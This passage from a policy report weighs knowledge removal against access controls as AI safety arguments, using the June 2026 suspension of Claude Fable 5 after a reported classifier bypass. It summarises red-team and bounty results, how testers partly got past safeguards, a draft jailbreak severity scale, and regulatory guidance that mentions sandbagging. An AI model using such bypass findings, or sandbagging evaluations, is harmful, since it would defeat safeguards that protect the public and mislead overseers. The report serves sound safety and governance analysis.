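That paper also points out that a decision-maker may care more about the chance of exceeding some level of harm than about the expected harm. The difference matters when people share solutions. In the invented example, a 48% chance of publication gives removal and the gate the same five-year average, about 2.2 successes. But the gate's expected number is about 2.2 whether or not someone publishes the weights, while removal's is 1.5 if nobody does and 3.1 if someone does. A reviewer who most wants to avoid the worse outcome would therefore prefer the gate.

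Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, argue that numbers make disagreements easier to locate and predictions easier to check. A prediction that a model will increase damage tenfold is easier to prove wrong than a claim that it will increase damage "significantly". This is a good reason to ask for numbers, although Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is very little data on harm from AI to check them against. A year without a catastrophic attack is also weak evidence that an estimate was right. In the invented example, if successful attacks were independent, the chance of a year without one would be about 52% even with an unguarded model.

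Murray and colleagues also discuss why it is hard to be confident in a conclusion that depends on many claims. If an argument needs ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. They think giving each input as a range and carrying the ranges through the calculation partly solves the problem. This can show how uncertainty in the listed inputs affects the result, but it does not account for attack methods the experts left out.

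## The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government responded to one reported jailbreak of the model by imposing export controls. Anthropic switched the model off for everyone, and the government lifted the controls 18 days later. The government published little of its reasoning, which limits what we can learn from the episode about safety claims that rely on controlling access.

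### One model in two versions

On 9 June, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as the version for general use, with classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Mythos 5 came without the cybersecurity classifiers, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations that defend important software, through the Project Glasswing programme.

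Anthropic could not have argued that this model was unable to help an attacker. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5 wrote working exploits for known weaknesses in the Firefox browser in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's case for the public release therefore depended on controlling access. The classifiers would pass dangerous requests to Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 would give no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 did.

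That conclusion depends on the classifiers reacting early enough. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on a benchmark of weaknesses in the Chrome browser's code, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns. The model may have done some useful work for an attacker before then.

### What testers found before launch

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic says that testers spent thousands of hours in total red-teaming the model before launch. The testers included the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic staff, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. The system card describes several of these tests.

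| Testers | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions about attacks, then some steps of longer attacks |
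| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier attack | A working Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per attempt | 5% of tasks completed |

The best-known figure, over 1,000 hours of external bounty work without a universal jailbreak, comes from the first row. Anthropic's launch announcement reported it but did not mention that the participants had attacked a different model. The classifier was the same, but the detector that reads the model's internal activity was a version trained for Opus 4.8. The figures also work out to an average of about 36 seconds per attempt, so many attempts were probably shallow.

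Anthropic also acknowledges that participants could not automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after the safeguards blocked them. The company's own automated attacker could return to earlier points, and it completed 5% of the tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its default safeguards. That is a large improvement, but Anthropic developed this attacker to improve the classifiers, and outsiders may attack differently.

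Experts made more progress than the bounty hunters, as they had against Anthropic's earlier classifiers. Within hours, the AI Security Institute got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Two days later, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to carry out a whole one. The institute warned against treating these times as a measure of robustness, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks. Anthropic had said it expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. It launched Fable 5 while the institute was still working on its attack.

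For these tests, Anthropic used offensive tasks that its older models could usually complete, so a failure to complete one was probably due to the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. But the tests mainly measured whether an attacker could complete an offensive task. They did not establish how serious it would be if the model only found some vulnerabilities, which the government soon had to judge.

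### The order of 12 June

On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. According to the Bloomberg story *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (Newstimes, 2026), Lutnick ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals in any country without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

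Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could not cut off only the people the order covered. It switched off both models for all customers the same day.

Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter raised possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. The letter did not explain why the safeguards were inadequate, and the Bloomberg story says that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Anthropic said that the letter contained no specific details of the concern, and that the government had described the suspected jailbreak only verbally.

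The government gave a fuller account in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, appeared before a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He cited no findings from the evaluation behind the order in the exchange S&P Global reports.

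The legal basis was also uncertain. Export-control experts told Reuters that the rules do not cover remote access, which is how people use a hosted model. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a prompt from abroad. The answer matters for access claims generally, because a developer that keeps the weights in its own country may still have to satisfy a regulator about every foreign user.

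A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before launch and approved its release. If so, the government changed its mind within days, and the most obvious new evidence it had was the report of the bypass. But the claim comes from one unnamed source on the company's side of the dispute.

### Anthropic's defence

The report came from researchers at Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they had bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

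Anthropic accepted that the researchers had bypassed a safeguard, but argued that the bypass was narrow because it exposed one kind of behaviour, and that this behaviour gave attackers nothing new. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tried, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit.

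Some outside experts agreed. *'It's not a jailbreak'* (Ma, 2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, who had read the Amazon paper after Anthropic showed it to her and considered the technique a way to get help that defenders need. Reuters reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. Amazon declined to discuss what it tells governments.

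Anthropic had justified releasing Fable 5 by arguing that misusers would find it very hard to get past the classifiers. After somebody got past one, the company argued in its defence that the exposed ability added little to the tools attackers already had. Red teaming cannot establish that, so Anthropic turned to capability evaluations of other models. OpenAI had made a similar argument when it compared gpt-oss with rival open-weight models.

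The argument fits the design of Fable 5, in which Opus 4.8 answers requests that the classifiers flag. If Opus 4.8 finds the same vulnerabilities without a bypass, as Anthropic says, the Amazon researchers obtained roughly what Opus 4.8 would have given them.

Anthropic also says it set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. This creates a safety margin, so a minor jailbreak may expose some blocked behaviour without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic says the Amazon bypass fell within this margin. The margin has the same purpose as the gap between a model's score and the danger threshold in an inability claim, but Anthropic shows its width only in a diagram and gives no measurement.

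The comparison with weaker models also has a gap, because it covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, which are a lower bound on what the technique could extract. Someone using it on harder software might have found flaws that no weaker model could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to its strongest models, but the tests it describes do not include harder software. A capability evaluation that a model fails has the same limitation, because it also sets only a lower bound on what the model can do.

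### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first, even though it had fewer safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote in a letter of 26 June that the Commerce Department had evaluated "diversion risks" and found appropriate safeguards in place for a list of named organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies.

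This order makes sense if the main worry was who would use the model. Anthropic controls access to Mythos 5 by choosing its customers, and the government could read the customer list. Anyone can become a Fable 5 customer, so the classifiers have to stop misuse.

Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 to target the reported technique. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also raises more false alarms in ordinary coding and debugging. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, security specialists were already complaining that the classifiers blocked legitimate defensive work.

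The 99% figure shows that Anthropic repaired the weakness Amazon had found, but it gives little information about techniques that nobody has reported yet. The repair also does not show how quickly Anthropic can patch a model in service, because the company did the work while Fable 5 was offline and no attacker could use the bypass.

Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers also tested both the old and the new safeguards "and agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Anthropic gives no figures or methods for these tests, and no CAISI publication confirms the verdict. Lutnick made a broader public statement, quoted in Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

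If Anthropic reports the verdict correctly, CAISI thought highly of the safeguards that were in place when its own department restricted the model. CAISI may have formed this view only after the order. The department may also have worried about a threat that strong classifiers did not resolve, such as foreign intelligence services with the skill and patience to bypass them. Without CAISI's account, it is unclear whether the new classifier changed the government's assessment or only gave it a reason to lift the controls.

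The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do, according to Lutnick's letter:

- detect and address security risks proactively
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

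Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The approval therefore depends on Anthropic's future conduct as well as the safeguards it had in June. This condition is enforceable because Anthropic hosts the model and can switch it off again.

Anthropic announced more detailed plans of its own, promising to give government testers early access to new models and their safeguards, quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks, and share its fixes for independent testing. This would let government testers check the company's claims about controlling access, but the public would benefit only if the testers published their results.

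### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak is. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale it had been working on with its Glasswing partners, who include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft covers only cybersecurity and rates jailbreaks on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Scores low if | Scores high if |
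|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Weaker models or common tools can do the same | It gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works across many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
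| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding scores on such a scale is roughly like multiplying the underlying factors, which is sensible because a technique that is both broad and easy to obtain is much worse than one that is only broad. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0.

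Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer had no quick repair, or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with others.

A count of red-team hours mainly measures discoverability, or how hard a jailbreak is to find. It does not measure how useful the answers are, how many kinds of attack the technique allows, or how much skill the next person needs to use it. Once somebody posts the jailbreak online, the hours stop mattering even for discoverability, because the jailbreak then gets the full score on that factor.

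The scale could have given the June dispute a clearer focus. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon bypass provided no capability gain and would be rated level 0. Someone who disagreed would have to name an ability that the bypass exposed and that weaker models lack. Arguing about that would be more useful than arguing about whether to call the technique a jailbreak. But the first axis, capability gain, could decide the whole case, so it matters a great deal who scores it, because a developer that rates the gain at zero never reaches the rule against lowering the level.

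Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell then would have been severe. The same jailbreak, producing the same behaviour, would get level 0 today because attackers can now find the flaw with any scanner.

This reasoning is sound for a single jailbreak. But if the whole industry uses it as a standard, small increases in what attackers can do add up, a problem Wallace and colleagues raised about open-weight releases.

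Anthropic has since relaxed its own controls in this area. It says that Fable 5.1, the successor it released in September 2026, allows vulnerability discovery in source code. It still aims to block the same potentially risky dual-use exchanges as before. Within three months of the order, the company had therefore chosen to openly allow work similar to what the Amazon researchers had needed a bypass to get.

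The scale would need changes before anyone used it for biology. It gives its top score for capability gain to jailbreaks that help experts and a lower score to those that help only novices, but safety cases about biological weapons often focus more on novices.

### Why the government acted

Doubts about the safeguards are one possible explanation for the order. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if people could easily jailbreak Fable 5, the model might pose foreseeable national security risks serious enough to prompt a government to intervene. On this view, even a narrow bypass three days after launch suggested that worse ones might follow. Officials who did not yet know how widely the technique worked had some reason to suspend access before investigating.

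The government was already in dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Bove cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had resisted. An official who distrusted the company might have demanded stronger evidence from it than from a rival.

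The dispute is unlikely to explain everything, because OpenAI also faced restrictions that month. Thomas and colleagues report that OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. This suggests a wider concern about powerful hosted models, although a request before launch is much milder than an order that takes a model out of service.

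Critics objected mainly to the process. Kessler told Congress that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to single companies. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and argues that it undercuts global safety and governance. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

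The process also affects the evidence in later safety cases. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, wrote on X that AI companies might keep more models in-house and become less willing to discuss vulnerabilities with the government, Ma reports. Access claims depend on people reporting jailbreaks promptly. If reporting a minor jailbreak can take a product off the market for weeks, a company has a reason to search less thoroughly or disclose less of what it finds.

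Anthropic never claimed to have removed the model's cybersecurity knowledge, so the decision offers no direct comparison between access controls and knowledge removal. It does show that thousands of hours of testing without a universal jailbreak were not enough to prevent an order once officials had seen a concrete bypass. The government has not said what persuaded it to lift its controls, so the case cannot show which evidence would have been enough.

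The outcome might also have been different in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with classifiers that blocked almost all biology requests. In August the company narrowed the classifiers, which cut biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests, but it kept blocking dual-use subjects such as virology. Its assessments indicate that Fable 5 could give malicious actors abilities they could not find elsewhere. If somebody got past the classifiers and obtained those abilities, Anthropic could not argue that weaker models offer the same help.

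## What official rules and outside reviewers ask of each claim

The US government gave little reasoning for its June order, so other developers learned little from it about what evidence officials want. Rules and guidance from the European Union, the US government and the UK AI Security Institute are more informative. They mostly cover how to gather evidence, so readers have to infer any preference between the two claims from what the documents require for each, from published reviews, and from decisions such as the one about Fable 5.

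### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which includes helping people make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to meeting those duties, but following it does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety and security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

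Developers that sign the Code must divide each major risk into measurable tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, with at least one tier above the model's current level. They also describe in advance which safeguards each tier would require. A model below the tiers that require safeguards can go on the market based largely on its capability evaluations, so the Code accepts inability claims. But each developer sets and justifies its own tiers, so a reviewer has to check both whether the tiers are in the right place and whether the model is below them.

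The appendices, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, give the detailed requirements for evaluations. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the misusers in the developer's risk scenarios. They must also give the model the tools it is likely to have in use and guard against sandbagging. Other people should be able to reproduce the results, and the developer must leave a safety margin in case the testers missed something or the model improves later. The testing team needs enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower the scores. This would catch the problem in Zhang and colleagues' study, where refusals and failures both scored zero.

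Barnett and Thiergart thought testers could in principle meet a standard like this. The standard is most demanding for an open-weight model, where testers may have to match a skilled group of attackers.

A developer that relies on safeguards must do all of this and also test the safeguards. Its report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model at full ability. The more the case depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the developer must test it under attack. The developer must consider whether the safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has got past it, and how likely it is to become more or less effective. Hours of red-teaming help answer the first two questions. The third requires a forecast, such as Anthropic's estimate of how often an effective universal jailbreak would be public.

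The Code does not favor knowledge removal over other safeguards. Its examples of safeguards include filtering training data, filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and releasing it in stages. The Code requires the safeguards a developer chooses to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaks, given how the developer releases the model. This most naturally means that a data filter on an open-weight model has to withstand relearning, a classifier on a hosted model has to withstand jailbreaks, and a host that offers fine-tuning has to prepare for both. The Code does not specify how much retraining or how many hours of red teaming a safeguard must survive. Its example of data filtering is about removing text that might teach a model bad habits, such as giving an unfaithful account of its own reasoning, rather than removing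 dangerous knowledge.

The Code lists data filtering as a safeguard, which appears consistent with critics' view that removal is only another form of control. This classification may make little practical difference. The Code's definition of a "model" covers versions with few or no safeguards, but if the developer filtered the data from the start, there may be no unfiltered version to test. Testers would then fine-tune the filtered model as an attacker might and evaluate the result. If it still could not reach the dangerous tier, the developer could make an ordinary inability claim. Unlearning, by contrast, leaves an earlier version that has the knowledge, and a developer that keeps this version has to include it in the assessment. The developer needs good evidence from relearning attacks whether removal counts as a safeguard or an inability.

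The Code also encourages precision. One recital gives the example of reducing biological risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities, and notes that this takes more technical effort. A developer could cite this recital to justify filtering single words and phrases, as Rathi and Radford do, rather than dropping whole documents, or to justify narrower classifiers like those Anthropic introduced for Fable 5 in August.

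Under the Code, a developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model. The new model must score no higher on benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, and must have no other known difference that materially raises the risk. The developer must also know the reference model well, which for another company's model includes having its weights. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it compared gpt-oss with o3. Wallace and colleagues warned that small increases in ability could add up with open-weight releases. The same could happen here, because the Code lets developers disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.

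### After the model is on the market

The Code is more specific about when a safety argument expires than about how much evidence is enough. The developer must state in advance which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its argument, and update its report if one occurs. It must also update the report if the model gains new tools or more computing power, or if better evaluation methods cast doubt on the old results. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update at least every six months. These rules apply to both claims, since better ways of drawing out a model's abilities can undermine an inability claim and new jailbreaks can undermine an access claim.

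If the risk becomes unacceptable, the developer must act, for example by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, enforcement measures such as recalls and demands for access to models became available on 2 August 2026. A recall can end access to a hosted model, but for an open-weight model it can stop only the official downloads.

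The Code also gives outsiders more freedom than the company bug bounties do. After launch, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The developer normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. A longer delay is allowed if publication would materially increase the risk, and a developer could easily claim this about a universal jailbreak it had not yet fixed. Testers in Anthropic's bounty need permission to publish a jailbreak even after the company has fixed it.

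### The American draft guidance

The main U.S. guidance on misuse is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second public draft of voluntary guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. The institute was part of NIST, the standards agency, which took comments on the draft until 15 March 2025.

For an inability claim, the draft suggests starting with automated or otherwise inexpensive tests, which may indicate that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, and running more precise and expensive ones if the results are unclear or worrying. This order is sensible for a model that is weak in general but riskier for one that has been through unlearning, because Pal's review found that multiple-choice accuracy often makes unlearning look more successful than it is. The developer might see such a model pass the inexpensive test and never run the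 one that would reveal its remaining knowledge.

The draft also recommends improving the model's scores with better prompts, software tools and fine-tuning. If an attacker could put in more effort than the testers did, the developer should allow for the difference when interpreting the results. The developer should describe each evaluation in enough detail for others to reproduce it.

The advice on testing safeguards is that a developer should choose red team members who are independent and able to succeed, then give them a clear task, a measure of success and a reason to try. The task should be no harder than causing the real harm, because failure at a harder task would reveal little about what a misuser could achieve. If the red team has less time or expertise than a real attacker, the developer can compensate by giving it extra access or dividing the task into parts. The developer should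 also consider waiving terms of service and legal liability that might discourage testers.

One recommendation that helps tell the two claims apart is for the developer to find the lowest level of access at which the red team succeeds, on a range from using the model through an interface to holding its weights. If a capable team fails even with the weights, the developer has some evidence of inability. If the team succeeds only with the weights, the safety case depends on keeping them secure. If it succeeds by prompting alone, the access controls have a weakness that any customer might find.

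The draft calls safeguards "often underdeveloped and brittle" and says that few techniques exist to judge whether they are adequate in real conditions. It gives the example of a model that refuses a harmful request but complies when the user rewords it. This description is now out of date for the best-defended hosted models. The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), recorded a large increase in the time experts needed to jailbreak leading models for biological misuse, although they eventually succeeded every time.

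The draft also warns that in capability tests, success on one task may not predict success on another, even when the tasks look related. It adds that an inexpensive benchmark may suggest a danger that more realistic tests do not confirm. That error would lead a developer to add unnecessary safeguards. A weak test that misses a real ability is more dangerous for an inability claim.

The draft also makes security a condition of relying on restricted access. If a model's safety depends on keeping it confidential, the developer should build it only after sufficiently reducing the risk of theft. According to a passage from the first draft quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, offering fine-tuning leaves a developer with fewer ways to prevent jailbreaks, and sharing the weights leaves it with fewer ways to monitor and respond to misuse.

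The first draft had critics on both sides. TechFreedom (2024) argued that some of its practices did not apply to open-source models, and that it ignored how their risks compared with those of closed models and other technologies. The second draft covers only the additional risk a model introduces, so a developer can argue, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, that its model adds little to what is already available. CDT and Data & Society, two American non-profits, wanted more guidance on what developers should tell the companies that build on their models, particularly about how fragile safeguards become once somebody adapts a model. Such a warning would be especially useful when a developer leaves most safety measures to those companies, as Mistral appears to do.

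BABL AI's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* reports that the first draft, like the European Code, listed both data filtering and limits on access as examples of safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents leading developers, also classes filtering and unlearning as mitigations, but says researchers are still studying how well they work. It warns that people can get around them by adding the missing knowledge through fine-tuning or while using the model. Together, these two attacks defeated every defence O'Brien and colleagues tested.

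### Five steps for judging safeguards

The UK institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* is about safeguards that stop users from getting harmful help, so it mostly concerns access claims. AISI recommends that developers follow five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, who might try to get past them, and what the developer is assuming.
2. Describe the planned safeguards.
3. Gather evidence that they work, for example from red teams, fixed sets of test prompts and automated attacks.
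4. Plan how to reassess them regularly.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

The first step turns a rule for users into a claim that testers can check. For example, a company's policy might forbid customers from using its model for cyberattacks. The corresponding requirement is that the safeguards prevent such use, and they could fail to do so even if the policy is clear and most customers obey it.

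In the second step, AISI distinguishes safeguards by purpose. Some stop a person with access to the system from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Others stop dangerous people from getting access, and "maintenance" safeguards keep both kinds effective over time. Anthropic's layers include all three: classifiers to block harmful answers, checks on organisations that want a version without classifiers, and a bounty that helps the company find weaknesses to repair.

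Outsiders can contribute by collecting evidence, as bounty platforms do, or by examining what the developer has collected. AISI would also like developers to show their final justification to third parties and publish it, with sensitive parts removed if necessary. But the developer sets the requirements and decides whether it has met them, and the process does not cover safeguards against model theft. A developer could therefore complete all five steps and still have a weak safety case, because it set an easy requirement or because someone could steal the weights.

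A developer could apply the same steps to unlearning, with unlearning as the safeguard and relearning attacks as the evidence. This would work reasonably well for a hosted model, but for an open-weight model the fourth step would only inform the next release.

In its post on Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the AI Security Institute (AISI) treats inability as a separate argument, in which a developer assesses a model's capabilities and the likely threats and argues that the risk is acceptable even without safeguards. This argument also needs regular review. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists events that can change what people can do with a model, including the release of new software for running agents, the discovery of new ways to draw out abilities, and a decision to offer fine-tuning. The developer of a hosted model controls whether to offer fine-tuning,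 but it cannot stop other people from inventing better tools.

### Shlegeris's prediction

In early 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, which quotes him, reports that developers had until then reasoned that a model that does badly on a biology quiz can hardly help someone build a weapon. But models were quickly getting better at these tests. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about correcting errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access.

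Shlegeris's prediction came true within months for biology and the leading hosted models. In August, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that until three months earlier, AI companies had claimed their models lacked dangerous capabilities. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons.

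That does not mean anyone had demonstrated the danger. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices that summer, the models made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed the core tasks. The inability argument failed because the developer has the burden of proof and the models' test scores no longer left a comfortable margin. Safety cases are supposed to work this way, but it means a failed inability argument is weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

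The prediction did not hold for some other models and risks. OpenAI made an inability argument for gpt-oss in August 2025, and Meta made one in 2026 for Muse Spark, covering cyberattacks and loss of control. Companies still make such arguments, mostly for weaker models and for abilities that developed later.

Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that developers were "not at all" ready for the switch to access claims. Tests of safeguards were so rudimentary and inconsistent that building a credible safety case on them was nearly impossible. Geoffrey Irving of the UK institute had written the previous August that nobody could yet build full safety cases for models significantly more advanced than those of the time. Developers switched anyway, because their models had become too capable for the old argument. Clymer and colleagues' template and Anthropic's report on its safeguards have since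 given reviewers worked arguments to criticise. There has been less progress on standardising the tests, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties still define success differently.

Stein-Perlman's post comes close to a direct comparison of the two claims. He recalls writing earlier that the companies' evaluation reports did not support their claims that their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities. He is less critical of the safeguards that replaced those claims. In the version on his blog, AI Lab Watch, he concedes that the safeguards might be adequate against misuse through a company's API, but says the companies do not seem to be planning seriously for theft of the weights. This is one commentator's view from 2025, but it is plausible because both criticisms concern known weaknesses. Capability tests may miss an ability, and access controls fail once the weights leave the company.

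### How reviewers have treated real cases

Government testers tend to avoid judging whether a model is safe. techUK (2024), a trade association, reported that the UK AI Safety Institute did not intend its evaluations to certify systems as safe or unsafe, and that it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. Confidentiality makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass, but it also prevents other researchers from checking the institute's work. Some secrecy is probably unavoidable. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can evaluate national-security risks, because doing so requires very sensitive knowledge.

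Reviewers of inability claims have mostly examined whether the evidence was strong enough for the conclusion. The outside reviewers of gpt-oss pressed OpenAI for a stronger attack and better tests. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming found that its top-level claim was broader than the argument for it. Both groups found ways to improve the evidence, but neither could rule out abilities the tests had missed.

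Reviewers of access claims usually try to break the safeguards and report how far they got. When the UK institute broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, it gave readers definite evidence about one version of one system. Such results look worse for the developer than a list of suggested improvements, but an access claim can survive them because the host can repair the weakness and the claim allows for some successful attacks. An inability claim is false for a model if testers bring out the dangerous ability under conditions an attacker could match, and the developer then has to rely on something else.

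Reviewers can show in an afternoon that a safeguard failed, but a hidden ability may go unnoticed for years. This partly explains why there are many published jailbreaks and few published refutations of inability claims, and it may make the record of access claims look worse than it is.

Both kinds of reviewer depend on the developer for access to hosted models. External evaluators often get only limited access, which makes their tests less rigorous. For instance, evaluators who can only send prompts cannot run a relearning attack, and if they cannot see which classifier blocked a request, they will take longer to find that classifier's weaknesses.

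### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, safety researchers at the University of York, have a more basic objection to how AI developers and researchers use safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* they argue that most work in the field concentrates on whether a finished model is safe to deploy. They contrast this with aviation, where testing is only one part of the argument. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, so the evidence for those decisions also belongs in the safety case.

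By this standard, a developer should also document how it made the model, including what it left out of the training data and why. This documentation would strengthen an inability claim based on filtering, since a reviewer could check the filter as well as the exam scores. Developers would still need to test the model, since a filter can look good and still fail, as one of Chen and colleagues' filters did.

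Feakins and colleagues also follow the usual order in safety engineering, which is to eliminate a hazard if possible and otherwise reduce the risk. That order seems to favour removing knowledge over controlling access to it. In their example, though, they say developers cannot completely design out knowledge about weapons because the training data are so large, and they move on to refusal training and other guardrails. They give filtering too little consideration, since O'Brien and colleagues filtered their whole training set with little downside. Filtering still only reduces the hazard, because an attacker may be able to restore the knowledge.

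British safety law requires whoever is responsible for a risk to make it "as low as reasonably practicable". They can stop only when reducing it further would take a sacrifice grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If regulators applied this principle to AI, a host with good access controls might have to explain why it had not also filtered its training data. It could cite the harm that filtering does to legitimate biology, but it would need evidence of that harm.

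The paper also criticises Goemans and colleagues' template for inability arguments. In one place, the template offers evidence for the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks without arguing why that evidence is enough. Inability claims especially need this argument, because a low score supports the claim only if the developer can explain why a better tester or a new method would not have produced a high score.

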